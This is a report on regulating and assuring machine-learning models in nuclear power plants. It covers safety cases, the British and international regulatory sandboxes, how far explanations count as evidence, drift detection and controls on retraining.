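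Operators learn to diagnose faults partly by doing it. If a model identifies the fault before they have looked at the readings, they get less practice, yet they will need that skill most when the model fails. There is little evidence from nuclear plants on how quickly crews would lose it. In the chemical-plant experiment, people knew less about the state of the plant after using decision support for a short time. That is a different problem from losing diagnostic skill, but it would also make it harder to take over.

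Licensed operators in the US already take an operating test every year and complete a requalification programme at least every two years. Plants could use this training to have crews diagnose some events with the model switched off and others with the model giving wrong advice. They should plan the wrong advice in advance, because if the model is wrong in 3 percent of scenarios and an operator sees 30 scenarios a year, there is a 40 percent chance that she won't see any mistakes that year.

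Instructors should therefore deliberately include model mistakes in exercises, some with convincing explanations. They should also tell operators how often the model is actually wrong, because an exercise full of errors could teach them to distrust it. In the plant, operators who have time could make their own diagnosis before looking at the model's. Similarly, the researchers in the chemical-plant experiment suggested saving decision support for cases where time pressure prevents people from using the normal procedures.

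A model may stop giving advice because a sensor has failed or the readings are unfamiliar, probably at a difficult moment for the crew. A blank screen would leave them to work out what had happened, so it would be more useful to show which readings caused the model to stop, when it last gave a valid diagnosis and how long remains before a trip. The screen should also clearly mark the old diagnosis as out of date so that nobody keeps acting on it.

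Handing back control of equipment needs more care. If a network has opened a feedwater valve to 54 percent and the conventional controller would set it to 46 percent, an abrupt switch would disturb the water level just as the operator is trying to understand the problem. The conventional controller should start from the valve's current position and adjust it gradually. The operator needs to see that position, which way the valve is moving and whether she or the controller is controlling it.

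A licensee can measure on a simulator how long crews need to take over from the model. If a crew needs one minute to notice the change, two to understand the plant's condition and one to act, it uses four of the five minutes in the steam-generator example. The average time is not enough, because a slower crew might need six minutes. If some crews can't take over in time, the licensee shouldn't count the operator as a protection against the model's failure, and a conventional system should take over instead.

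## Making the case to the regulator

A licensee that wants to use a model may have test results, explanations, simulator trials with operators and an analysis of the equipment that limits the effects of a wrong output. The regulator also needs an argument that connects this evidence to a conclusion about safety. Regulators and companies have practised building such arguments in regulatory sandboxes, where they work through a proposed use of AI together, but none of these exercises was a licensing decision.

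### Britain's goal-setting approach

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the licensee to choose how to meet them. Some other hazardous industries in Britain are regulated in a similar way. Offshore oil and gas operators, for example, have to submit safety cases as a result of the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, according to NCC Group (2026).

The central goal is to meet the ALARP standard, which in practice requires a licensee to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and effort it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR often judges compliance against established good practice. If most plants fit a certain valve with two position sensors, a licensee that wants to fit only one needs a good reason. Good practice for AI is still emerging, so a licensee has fewer examples to follow and has to compare the model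 directly with the alternatives.

ONR expects the comparison to cover the plant's whole life. An inspection model might make results less certain in its first year but spare inspectors radiation exposure for the next 30 years. The licensee could add checks during that first year, provided the risk stays tolerable and ALARP throughout. A fair comparison also needs data on how the model performs in real use, and ONR notes that such data are often limited for AI.

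Under this flexible approach, companies sometimes find it hard to work out what ALARP requires and to show that they have met it, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. ONR considers goal-setting better suited to new technology than detailed rules, which take time to catch up. But detailed rules can save developers wasted effort. The American rules on emergency core cooling make it fairly clear in advance that a purely data-driven model won't qualify, whereas a British developer might discover a similar problem only after building the model.

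### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support it. Adelard used this structure in a common framework for the mock cases in Britain's first nuclear AI sandbox, which ONR ran in 2023 with the Environment Agency, the regulator of radioactive waste and discharges in England. The two regulators published the framework's top level in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

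The framework starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test that directly, so Adelard replaced it with the claim that the system meets its requirements. The replacement works only if meeting the requirements is enough to make the system acceptable. A model might find 90 percent of all cracks, as its requirements demand, and still be unsafe because it misses most of the deep ones. The licensee therefore has to support three claims:

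- The requirements are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them initially.
- The system will meet them in the future.

The claim about requirements is especially hard to support for a trained model, because the model has no complete specification. The other two claims are somewhat easier to support than they look, because they concern the whole system, including the people and conventional equipment around the model. For example, if a network adjusts a feedwater valve, the licensee could rely on the fixed limits around the network.

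### The 2023 case on structural integrity

Participants in the sandbox used this framework for two mock cases. One concerned a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure where robot arms handle highly radioactive material. The other concerned structural integrity, the ability of vessels, pipes and other components to withstand loads without failing. Industry representatives first proposed using AI with digital twins, computer models that track a real component, to help show how long components would last. This proved difficult, so the participants moved it to a separate workshop and concentrated on a narrower claim, that inspections find defects before components fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, have about a 90 percent chance of detecting a defect.

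At present, a panel of experts considers the inspection results and decides what to do. The participants looked at three ways to add a model:

- **Advice:** the model analyses the inspection report and gives its result to the panel.
- **Reviewable decisions:** the model bypasses the panel, but people can review what it decides.
- **Continuous decisions:** the model monitors the component all the time and makes decisions that nobody reviews.

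The participants expected human experts to keep making the most important decisions, at least initially. One suggestion was that a panel member could represent the AI system in discussions. That person would need a usable explanation, because the other experts would ask why the model had flagged one weld and not another. The participants also wanted users to begin with a "spirit of distrust", since people tend to trust technology. But they recognised that staff might eventually have to justify overruling the model.

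ONR and the Environment Agency suggested treating AI components as black boxes. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised licensees to assume a failure probability of 1. Participants discussing the glovebox thought that putting a reliability figure on an AI component could encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade of reliability, had also been unsuccessful.

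How much this assumption disadvantages the licensee depends on the model's role. Suppose a group of welds contains 100 serious defects, of which inspectors find 90. A model that reanalyses their data might find five of the ten they missed. If the model is assumed to fail, the licensee can still claim only the original 90. But the model does no harm as long as the panel doesn't dismiss the inspectors' findings because of its output.

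The result is worse if the model is used to select which welds the inspectors can skip. If it removes a tenth of the welds and does no better than chance, the inspectors will never examine about ten of the 100 defects. They will find 90 percent of the other 90, or 81. A model that tended to skip defective welds would reduce the number found further.

The licensee could keep the most important welds on the inspection list whatever the model recommends. It might then argue that skipping some of the others is ALARP, because inspectors receive less radiation or can spend the time on welds that matter more.

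ONR's view of machine learning also depended on the component's safety significance. For components of low significance, machine learning could inform automated processes. For more significant ones, it could help to optimise safety margins if the licensee treated the uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant components, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument, although it might help engineers understand how conservative the existing margins are.

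### Where an explanation counts as evidence

A licensee could develop the three claims in more detail for a model that recommends which welds to inspect. The table gives an illustration.

| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every kind of crack that matters | Fracture analysis, past inspections and review by materials specialists | Cases where the model responds to something the requirements don't mention, such as the weld's shape |
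| The model finds enough cracks of each kind | Blind tests on cracked specimens | Evidence that the model responds to the echo from the crack |
| The model cannot remove the most important welds from the inspection list | Design and tests of the conventional software that holds the list | Nothing |
| The panel can recognise doubtful advice | Trials with inspectors that include wrong advice | The account that the panel sees, if the trials show that it helps |
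| The system will meet its requirements in the future | Monitoring and controls on changes | A record of what the model relied on when the regulator accepted it |

For crack detection, the explanation helps justify extending the blind-test results to cracks that weren't in the test specimens. If the explanation is unfaithful, that inference fails, but the test results remain valid. The safety case should make clear to an assessor which claims depend on the explanation.

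Explanations are stronger evidence against a claim than for it. One well-tested case in which the model relied on the weld's shape shows that it doesn't always respond to the crack, but even a hundred sensible heat maps can't show that it always does. A licensee should therefore report its searches for bad explanations, including the number of cases it examined, not just a selection of good ones.

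"The model is explainable" is also too vague to serve as a claim. In its *Route Map*, Adelard recommends turning general principles such as explainability into claims and narrower sub-claims, then identifying the evidence for each. For a fouling alarm, a testable sub-claim might be that setting the two readings named in the explanation to normal values cancels at least 95 percent of alarms. An assessor can check that figure and ask why the licensee considers 95 percent sufficient.

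### Weld radiographs in the 2026 sandbox

ONR led another sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, with more than 20 people from ten organisations (ONR, 2026). The companies supplied more detail about their plans than in 2023, which let participants examine the evidence more closely. Both uses considered in the sandbox involved supervised learning from images or video, with models that do not keep learning in service.

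One use came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. Radiographs, made by passing radiation through a weld, can reveal pores, long cavities called wormholes and places where the metal has not fused. A human radiographer currently assesses them. The proposed workflow is:

1. One model separates radiographs with defects from those without.
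2. Another model decides which defects are acceptable and which need action.
3. A qualified radiographer reviews every radiograph with a defect that needs action.
4. She periodically checks a sample of the radiographs that the models cleared.

Elsewhere in its report, ONR says the radiographer would check only a sample of the models' decisions, which would leave much more to the models. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 percent of the defects that need action, with 95 percent confidence. ONR reports an estimated benefit of about £20 million for a typical new power station.

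If 20 of 1,000 radiographs show a defect that needs action, models that find 90 percent of these will flag 18 and clear two by mistake. A radiographer who samples one in 20 of the cleared radiographs has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing either of those two. Sampling may show over time that the models are getting worse, but it won't catch many of the individual defects they miss.

Her review of the flagged radiographs can remove false alarms, but it can't recover defects that the models missed, and she could wrongly dismiss some that they found. If she dismisses one in ten of the 18 they found, about 16 remain. A radiographer who assessed all 1,000 images with a 90 percent detection rate would find 18. If she and the models both assessed every image and their errors were independent, together they would find nearly all 20, but the company would save much less work.

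An explanation helps the radiographer only with flagged radiographs, so blind tests have to be the main evidence that most cleared ones can safely go unchecked.

The developers trained and tested the models only on images of each type of defect, so their existing tests would not be enough. Such tests can show whether a model distinguishes one defect from another, but not how often it will raise a false alarm on a sound weld. Since welds are usually sound, a regulator would have good reason to ask for tests that include sound welds in realistic numbers.

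### Waste sorting and the role of a second check

The other use came from Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage older nuclear sites, and included separating intermediate-level waste from less radioactive low-level waste. Staff now identify items by eye and check them for gamma radiation, and ONR reports that this process puts no items in the wrong category. The companies want a model to replace the visual step so that they can sort faster while keeping that record. The model currently detects about 80 percent of its target items.

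The gamma detector makes an 80 percent model more plausible than it sounds, because it measures radioactivity directly and doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. But ONR describes the detector as verifying items the model identified. If a load contains 50 items the model should identify, it will miss about ten, and those might never reach the detector. The licensee would have to measure the remaining waste or show that another step would catch the missed items. Explaining why the model picked out the other 40 would not help find them.

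The companies are also considering a model that uses video of falling drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, then advises an operator how much to put in a storage container. Its initial target is to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. If it is right about 80 percent of drops and its errors are independent, it will meet this target in about 90 percent of sets. That would be a poor standard for automatic control, but a qualified person makes the final decision.

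### What the 2026 participants asked for

The participants worked through the same three claims as in 2023. For both uses, they also examined how people would work with the model. ONR's findings amount to a fairly practical list of demands on a licensee:

- state how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a missed defect
- identify what would catch or limit each kind of model failure
- compare the model with a method that doesn't use AI
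- show that the training data suit the task, especially if some of them are synthetic or come from another application
- define which decisions belong to the model and which to a person
- start with strict controls and relax them only when experience shows that they are unnecessary

The last item affects the design of the plant. If a waste-sorting line has no room for a second detector, the licensee can't add one when early results are disappointing. ONR therefore advises licensees to consider from the start whether their facilities can allow for later adjustments.

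In its findings on human trust, ONR lists clear explanations alongside transparent behaviour and visible uncertainty. For assurance of the model itself, it names the suitability of the system, the adequacy of the data, the robustness of the testing and the quality of the tools. This is consistent with the 2023 advice to treat AI components as black boxes.

At the concept stage, ONR identified no fundamental reasons why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, which is a much weaker conclusion than finding the systems safe. ONR based it on limited information and says the outcome for either use will depend on its detailed design. In some cases, other steps in the workflow partly made up for the model's failures. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a model that would act alone on a safety function.

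The choice of examples probably made a favourable result more likely. The companies were already considering these applications, and the project aimed partly to speed up the safe deployment of AI. Both applications also involve a single, fixed task, which makes them easier to validate.

### RegLab and the demand to "show their working"

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs an international sandbox called the Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab. Its first cycle considered a model that looks for anomalies in live plant data. About 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. Their organisations came from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the UK and the US.

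Their hypothetical system would compare readings from a large number of sensors with the plant's expected behaviour. It had four purposes:

- detect faults early
- understand and manage risk as the plant's condition changes
- schedule maintenance according to risk
- justify operating the plant closer to its limits

Early fault detection can add protection if the plant keeps its existing alarms, but operating closer to a limit reduces the protection the plant already has. For example, if a component must stay below 350 °C, the licensee might keep it at 340 °C to allow for an error of up to 10 °C. If a model estimates that the error is no more than 4 °C, the plant could run at 346 °C. If the model is wrong and the error is still 10 °C, the component could reach 356 °C. An explanation showing that the model used the right thermometers would not restore the lost margin.

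For such uses, participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, Nuclear News reports. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and using the AI only as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods. They also wanted independent verification of the data, records that let an auditor trace the data, and strict limits to keep the model within the conditions covered by its training data.

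Participants considered explainable AI essential to a safety justification, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. An AI system should be able to "show its working" through justifications that people can quantify and audit. For a pump alarm, this could mean storing the model version, the readings, the predicted values, the difference between them and the uncertainty, so that an assessor could reproduce the result months later. Neither a coloured chart with no underlying record nor a language model's fluent account of the alarm would meet that standard.

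The participants also concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for applications with high safety implications. This is the judgement of people who would have to build, use or regulate such systems, but the exercise didn't measure how a real detector performed. OECD NEA reports that the participants recommended working groups to develop good practice, whose priorities included standards for verification and validation, and practical boundaries for AI applications.

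In a later cycle, about 40 people from eight countries met in Jeju, Korea, in May 2026 to consider more autonomous systems, in which AI agents plan maintenance either under human supervision or fully autonomously. The findings were due to appear in a public report, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). A fully autonomous agent might act before anyone read an explanation, so explanations would mainly be useful for auditing its decisions afterwards.

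### What the regulator can check for itself

A regulator has better grounds for trusting a licensee's case when the regulator's own staff can repeat parts of the work, which is easier with some kinds of evidence than with others.

| Evidence | What the regulator's staff could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Run the model on cases they have chosen | Whether those cases represent future conditions |
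| Explanations | Repeat the tests of faithfulness | Whether the method works on cases they didn't try |
| Training data | Trace a sample back to plant records | Whether the developers left out awkward records |
| Conventional limits and monitors | Inspect the design and test the equipment | Whether the hazard analysis identified every dangerous output |

The regulator gains the most independence by choosing the test cases itself. Its staff could keep a set of radiographs that neither the licensee nor the supplier has seen and run the finished model on them. They would need new radiographs for each attempt, because a developer who learned the answers could adjust the model to fit. A regulator without enough cases could ask an independent laboratory to hold the test set.

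Supplier secrecy can rule out some of these checks. Many licensees will buy models instead of building them, and ONR warns that intellectual property issues may arise when they ask for evidence. If a supplier only lets customers submit inputs and see outputs, an assessor can still use LIME or replace inputs to see whether the output changes. But she can't randomise the network's weights or check whether the supplier used her test cases in training. She also may not be able to examine the reference data behind a SHAP chart.

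The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that a supplier may take on some governance tasks, but the licensee remains legally accountable. ONR also expects the licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge to judge what it is buying and how it could fail. The licensee therefore can't adequately answer a regulator's question just by saying that the supplier tested the model.

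ONR advises licensees to consider these issues early in their dealings with suppliers. A contract could give the licensee and the regulator confidential access to the model, the test results and a description of the training data. If the supplier refuses, the licensee could look for another product or give the model a smaller role, so that the case doesn't depend on the missing details. A short rule list would avoid much of the difficulty because anyone who can read it can check it, but some suppliers may be unwilling to disclose one.

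### Competence on both sides

Access is of little use to people who can't interpret what they receive. ONR says both licensees and regulators need to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of the application. At Salem, for example, suspecting that the random forest was using a bearing temperature as a proxy for the season required knowledge of both the model and the plant.

Without this combination of skills, a regulator's staff might give too much weight to a polished explanation because they don't know how to test it, or reject a sound statistical argument because it is unfamiliar. ONR reports that the specialist skills a licensee needs to be an intelligent customer are currently limited in the nuclear sector.

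The sandboxes have probably helped. Regulators who took part in 2026 said they understood the fundamentals of AI better and had more confidence in the licensees' approaches. These are their own assessments, and greater confidence is an improvement only if the approaches deserve it. Relying on the same few experts could also lead others to miss what those experts miss. Adelard produced the framework for the 2023 mock cases and has since advised ONR on how to regulate AI, so ONR may benefit from asking other specialists to challenge the structure of the argument.

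### Shared live data and legal responsibility

RegLab participants saw benefits in giving both operators and regulators access to live data on the plant's condition. They also saw a potential problem if this access shifted legal responsibility or regulatory expectations, according to Nuclear News.

Suppose a model flags an emergency pump, and the alert appears on screens at the plant and at the regulator's office. Nobody acts, and the pump later fails. The licensee might argue that the regulator saw the alert and raised no objection, while the regulator might ask why the licensee ignored it. If the regulator had no live access to the alerts, it would be clearer that the licensee was responsible for the decision.

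False alarms make the problem worse. In the earlier example, 100 pump models produced about 24 false alarms a day. Plant staff could dismiss many of these by checking the work log or reading another thermometer, but the regulator's staff might see only the alert and its explanation. If the regulator called about each alert, the licensee might make the models less sensitive to avoid the questions, and the models would then miss more real faults.

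A regulator can learn much of what it needs from a monthly record of the alarms and what staff did and found in response. It could use the record to calculate how often the alarms were right, which a live screen would not show. If the regulator also wants live access, it should agree in writing that seeing an alert doesn't count as approving the licensee's response.

### Independence after a sandbox

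A sandbox lets regulators comment on a proposal before a licensee has spent years on it, but it could compromise their independence. People who have helped to improve an idea may find it harder to reject later. To address this, ONR says that an independent regulatory team will assess any future application. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, say that RegLab is not a shortcut through regulatory processes, a permanent change to regulation or an endorsement of a technology.

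Because the sandbox is separate from the assessment, a licensee may spend months answering questions in it and then face different ones from the assessment team. The licensee can reuse the evidence and the structure of its argument, but it can't cite the sandbox as proof that the regulator has accepted either. The published findings can still help companies that didn't take part.

A separate team doesn't remove every source of pressure. ONR says its duty includes enabling licensees to grow as well as to comply with the law, and those aims can conflict when a promising system has weak evidence. Some failed proposals would be a sign of a healthy process. Before the 2023 pilot, the Civil Aviation Authority told ONR that its own sandboxes had a high failure rate. The nuclear participants narrowed the structural-integrity proposal and considered continuously learning systems unlikely to be justifiable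 in safety uses, but ONR's reports on the two sandboxes don't describe any chosen application as failing outright.

### Whether explainability should be a condition of acceptance

RegLab's participants came closest to making explainability a condition. OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* reports that panellists at another event also stressed the importance of explainability, transparency, validation and measuring uncertainty. The main argument for requiring explainability is that tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet. An assessor can't judge whether good results will extend to the rest without knowing what the model responds to. After an accident, investigators would also need to understand what went wrong.

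Adelard suggests that licensees may be able to justify only certain models for safety-critical functions, with models that people can understand preferred over those that perform best. It also says that explainability still needs to be defined for nuclear operations. Until it is, different assessors could apply the same condition in very different ways.

The British sandboxes offer more support for relying on architecture and tested performance. If the licensee assumes that the model always fails and conventional equipment still keeps the plant safe, that safety claim depends little on the reasons for the model's outputs. The licensee still has to show that the model is worth using, but can do so by measuring how much work the model saves or how many extra defects it finds. A blanket requirement for explanations could exclude useful models of this kind, and could encourage suppliers to add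 persuasive charts just to satisfy the regulator.

The disagreement is mostly about cases where safety depends on the model being right. The cleared radiographs are one example, because nobody would look at most of them again. The case for using the model on them could rest mostly on tested performance, since a laboratory can make enough defective welds for a demanding blind test. Explanations would be useful for finding shortcuts, but if a model passed such a test, it would be hard to justify rejecting it for poor explanations alone.

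A model used to justify running a reactor closer to its limits is harder to defend. Engineers can't reproduce every serious fault in the real plant, so the licensee needs some other reason to believe that the model will work in untested conditions. An explanation would be most valuable here, but nobody can test whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful to the model in those conditions either. The licensee would have a stronger case with an interpretable model based on physics, or with an independent physics calculation that confirms each result. If it can provide neither, the regulator has good reason to insist on the existing safety margin.

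## Keeping approval when the model or the plant changes

A safety case has to show that a model will keep meeting its requirements after the regulator accepts it. This is difficult because the evidence describes the plant as it was when the developers collected their data. If the plant changes enough, the old test results no longer show how well the model performs, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Engineers call such change drift.

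Suppose a model is wrong on 1 percent of records in ordinary conditions and 10 percent when an unusual combination of pumps is running. The overall error rate is 1.45 percent if the plant uses that combination 5 percent of the time, but rises to 3.7 percent if use increases to 30 percent, although every reading may still be within its approved range. Adelard therefore argues that a model's operating conditions have to include how often different inputs occur, as well as their limits.

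### Data drift and model drift

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the original data no longer represent the data the model receives in operation. In model drift, which researchers often call "concept drift", the model no longer represents the physical process it is meant to describe. In the notation of *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), data drift changes P(X), how often each set of readings occurs, and model drift changes P(Y|X), the probability of a condition, such as fouling, given those readings.

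An unusually cold winter at Salem might cause only data drift. The model would receive more cold-weather readings, but a given set of readings would still indicate the same plant condition. A power uprate, in which a licensee gets permission to run a reactor at higher power, could cause both kinds of drift. Suppose 5 percent more heat reaches the condenser and the flow of cooling water stays the same. A clean waterbox that used to warm the water by 15.5 °F would now warm it by about 16.3 °F. A model that reports fouling when the rise exceeds 16 °F would then raise false alarms.

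Replacing a thermometer can have the same effect if the new one reads slightly higher, even though the condenser hasn't changed. A new fuel cycle could affect the model that predicts moisture carryover. Rearranging familiar fuel might only give the model unfamiliar inputs, but a new fuel design could also change how those inputs relate to moisture in the steam.

Maintenance can cause drift overnight. *Power Plant Performance Modeling with Concept Drift* (2017) gives the example of washing a gas turbine, which makes its compressor more efficient and significantly increases the power output. The model has no reading for compressor efficiency, so it can't account for the change. Other drift is seasonal, or gradual, as when a sensor ages. Drift can also be local, affecting only part of the data, according to *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025). A plant-wide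 average could easily hide a faulty thermometer on one pump.

### Detecting drift

The simplest way to detect drift is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. This takes little effort, but *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out that errors may increase only after the data have changed. The comparison also requires knowing the correct answers. Staff can check for fouling when they open a waterbox, but a model that diagnoses rare accidents might run for years without a real accident to check it against.

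*Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) argues that errors are only loosely related to drift, since a simple model can smooth over a real change. It recommends monitoring the data directly. One program that does this is ADWIN, which keeps a window of past readings and tests whether current ones differ from them, as *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024) explains. In its basic form, ADWIN divides the window into older and newer readings and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than:

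ε = √[ ln(4n/δ) / 2m ], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ is the number of older readings, n₁ is the number of newer ones, and n is the total. The readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the temperature difference can range from 0 to 30 °F, the plant has a year of hourly readings, and δ is 0.05. If a new thermometer adds 4 °F to the average, detecting the change takes about 400 new readings, or 17 days. If it adds 2 °F, detection takes about 1,860 readings, or 11 weeks. A version of the test that accounts for how much the readings vary can detect the change sooner.

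The formula assumes that readings are independent, but consecutive hourly readings are usually similar, and a change of season could trigger an alarm every year. Engineers would do better to compare a suspect thermometer with another on the same pipe. A steady gap of 2 °F would probably be obvious within hours.

A drift alarm shows that conditions differ from those in which the licensee validated the model, not that the model is wrong. Retraining may not be the right response. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) mentions replacing a faulty sensor as one possible action. If developers instead retrained the model on the faulty readings, it would learn to treat the fault as normal.

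There is little evidence on how well drift detectors work in nuclear applications. INL's experiment with motor temperatures showed how misleading a model's confidence estimates can become when conditions change. However, the researchers created that change deliberately and did not measure how quickly a detector would have found it.

### Why most assurance work assumes a frozen model

A model that keeps learning in service could adapt to drift, but the licensee would then be running a different model from the one it tested. A model that updated itself daily would change about 20 times during the three weeks of simulations needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. It could also adapt to a fault. If a bearing wore out slowly, the model might keep adjusting the temperature it treats as normal and never raise an alarm.

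Adelard considers it infeasible to predict precisely how a model that keeps learning after deployment will change in response to new inputs. Adelard would limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the model might later do. Most assurance work therefore assumes that developers train the model once and freeze it before deployment.

A frozen model can still go out of date. Developers can make it more resilient by training it on a wider range of conditions, though it may then be less accurate in the usual ones. If a model used to work well, staff may keep trusting it after its performance has declined. Unless the plant changes very little, the licensee will probably have to retrain the model at some point.

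### What to decide at each change

Before using a retrained model, the licensee has to decide what has changed, which claims in the safety case are affected, how much to retest and whether the regulator must approve the change.

Adelard expects any retraining to require complete revalidation, because even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. If the tests reveal new kinds of error, the licensee may also have to repeat the hazard analysis. Adelard suggests this effort may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates.

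ONR takes a more flexible view in its 2026 sandbox report, stating that "not every change requires complete revalidation". It calls for a proportionate impact assessment to determine whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or safety functions that depend on it. The assessment would cover planned changes, such as maintenance, and unplanned ones, such as drift.

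These positions conflict less than they seem to, because many changes do not alter the model. The table shows how a licensee might apply both.

| Change | Main claim affected | Reasonable retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New thermometer of the same type | The inputs still mean what they did in training | Compare old and new readings, and rerun the model's tests if they differ by more than the documented accuracy |
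| New screen layout | Operators can recognise doubtful advice | Repeat the operator trials, but not the model's tests |
| Power uprate | The test data represent the plant | Test the model at the new power and retrain it if necessary |
| Wider limits on a valve the model controls | Every permitted output is safe | Repeat the analysis of valve positions and speeds |
| Retraining on new records | The model meets its requirements | Repeat all the model's tests and review the hazard analysis |

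A better overall score is not enough to justify replacing the old model. Suppose the old model makes 300 errors on 10,000 test records and the new one makes 200. The new model might have corrected 180 of the old errors and introduced 80 others. An engineer should examine those 80, because they could include serious faults that the old model caught.

Under section 50.59 or the British arrangements for modifications, whether the licensee needs approval depends on how the change could affect safety, not on how much retraining the developers did. Retraining may be fairly easy to justify for a network that adjusts a feedwater valve within fixed limits that retraining leaves unchanged. But if a model decides which welds inspectors can skip, a new pattern of errors could undermine the case the regulator accepted.

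The licensee should keep the old version of the model in case the new one performs badly. But if a power uprate has made the old version unreliable, restoring it would not be safe, and the plant would need to manage without the model.

### Moving a model to a new use

Putting an unchanged model to a new use can also invalidate the evidence. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a camera-based model that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. If the same model were used in a room containing safety-related equipment, the lighting, camera angles and likely sources of smoke could all be different, and missing a fire could have much worse consequences. The regulators raise a similar concern about moving a weld-inspection model from one type of metal to another.

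ONR says a licensee has to reassess the assurance case when it transfers a model to a new use, even if the safety claim is similar. The licensee would have to revalidate the system, though general lessons from the original use could speed up the work. Those lessons may be less useful if staff will depend more on the model. For example, a licensee that has used a model only to advise a panel of inspectors would know little about what happens when nobody reviews its decisions.

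### Pre-agreed change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to agree certain changes with it in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

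Deciding which changes belong in a plan can be difficult. In a draft policy for medical devices in general, the FDA recommended including only a limited number of changes, and it ruled out one example involving heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* questions that exclusion because the change didn't seem likely to introduce a new risk.

A nuclear plan for the fouling model might allow the licensee to retrain it once a year on new records from the same pumps. The licensee could install the retrained version only if, on a protected test set, that version found at least as many faults as the old one and raised no more false alarms. The plan would not cover adding a new type of sensor or using the model on emergency pumps.

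Such plans would be harder to use for rare faults. If a year produced only three new confirmed faults, a model that detects 70 percent of faults would have a 34 percent chance of finding all three. The licensee would need a large set of older or artificial cases, and would have to show that they still represented the plant.

No nuclear regulator appears to have adopted pre-agreed change plans as a formal approval route for AI. The three regulators' 2024 paper, which is not formal guidance, mentions a "pre-determined change control and notification process". ONR's proposed impact assessment would help a licensee decide how much to retest, but it would not give advance approval for future changes.

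The NRC has a reason to look at the FDA's approach. Dennis reports that the Southwest Research Institute recommended examining other federal agencies' work and developing guidance on data quality, rare events, fail-safe design and documentation. As of November 2026, however, the NRC still described application-specific considerations as future work. Demand may also be low so far, because plants mostly use AI for non-safety tasks, where a licensee can often update a model without asking the NRC.

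### Comparing explanations before and after retraining

Explanations can reveal changes in a model that test scores don't show. Suppose an engineer runs the old and new fouling models on the same 1,000 alarms. The old model relies mainly on the temperature difference in 900 of them, and the new one in only 600. In most of the other 400, the new model relies mainly on the bearing temperature. Even if both models are equally accurate, the new one may depend more on the season. The engineer could test it on summer faults before the plant installs it.

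However, retraining can change how much an alarm is attributed to each of several correlated sensors, even when the data stay the same. For example, when developers retrain the model on the old data with different random seeds, the number of alarms attributed mainly to the temperature difference might vary between 580 and 920. A fall from 900 to 600 would then be weak evidence that the new data caused the change.

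The engineer must also use the same SHAP reference records for both versions, because different records can change the explanation even if the model is identical. Suppose each degree above the reference average adds 0.05 to the fouling score. A reading of 20 °F then contributes 0.45 if the average is 11 °F, but 0.35 if it is 13 °F.

These comparisons can also help engineers investigate drift in a frozen model. If the bearing temperature's contribution grows for several months, they know which sensor and which part of the plant to check. But a new version of the model still needs retesting even if its explanations are similar to the old version's, because it can rely on the same inputs and make different mistakes.

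### Investigating a wrong recommendation

American licensees must report certain events, including many reactor trips, to the NRC in writing and describe what caused them. The three regulators warn that the causes of an AI failure will likely be hard to determine. Adelard adds that it is often meaningless to blame a particular part of a model or its weights. An investigator may still be able to find out what led to a wrong recommendation.

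Suppose a model advises staff to delay maintenance on a pump, which then fails and causes a reactor trip. The model gave the pump a failure score of 0.30, below the 0.50 that would have prompted maintenance. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Run the saved version of the model on the saved readings and confirm that it gives 0.30 again.
2. Use an explanation method to find which readings lowered the score. In this case, it points to a low bearing temperature.
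3. Check that thermometer against maintenance records and other instruments.
4. If it was stuck, replace its reading with a realistic one and run the model again.

If the score rises to 0.75, the faulty thermometer is enough to explain the wrong advice. If it stays near 0.30, the model probably would have missed the fault anyway, and the investigator should look for similar failures in the training data. She also needs to find out why staff accepted the advice. They may have had no other reading to check, or the screen may have hidden a warning.

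This reconstruction depends on records that the plant has to collect before anything goes wrong:

- the exact model version, the software that ran it and its settings
- the training and test data, including their order, and the training process
- the readings as they left the sensors and as they reached the model after any cleaning or gap-filling
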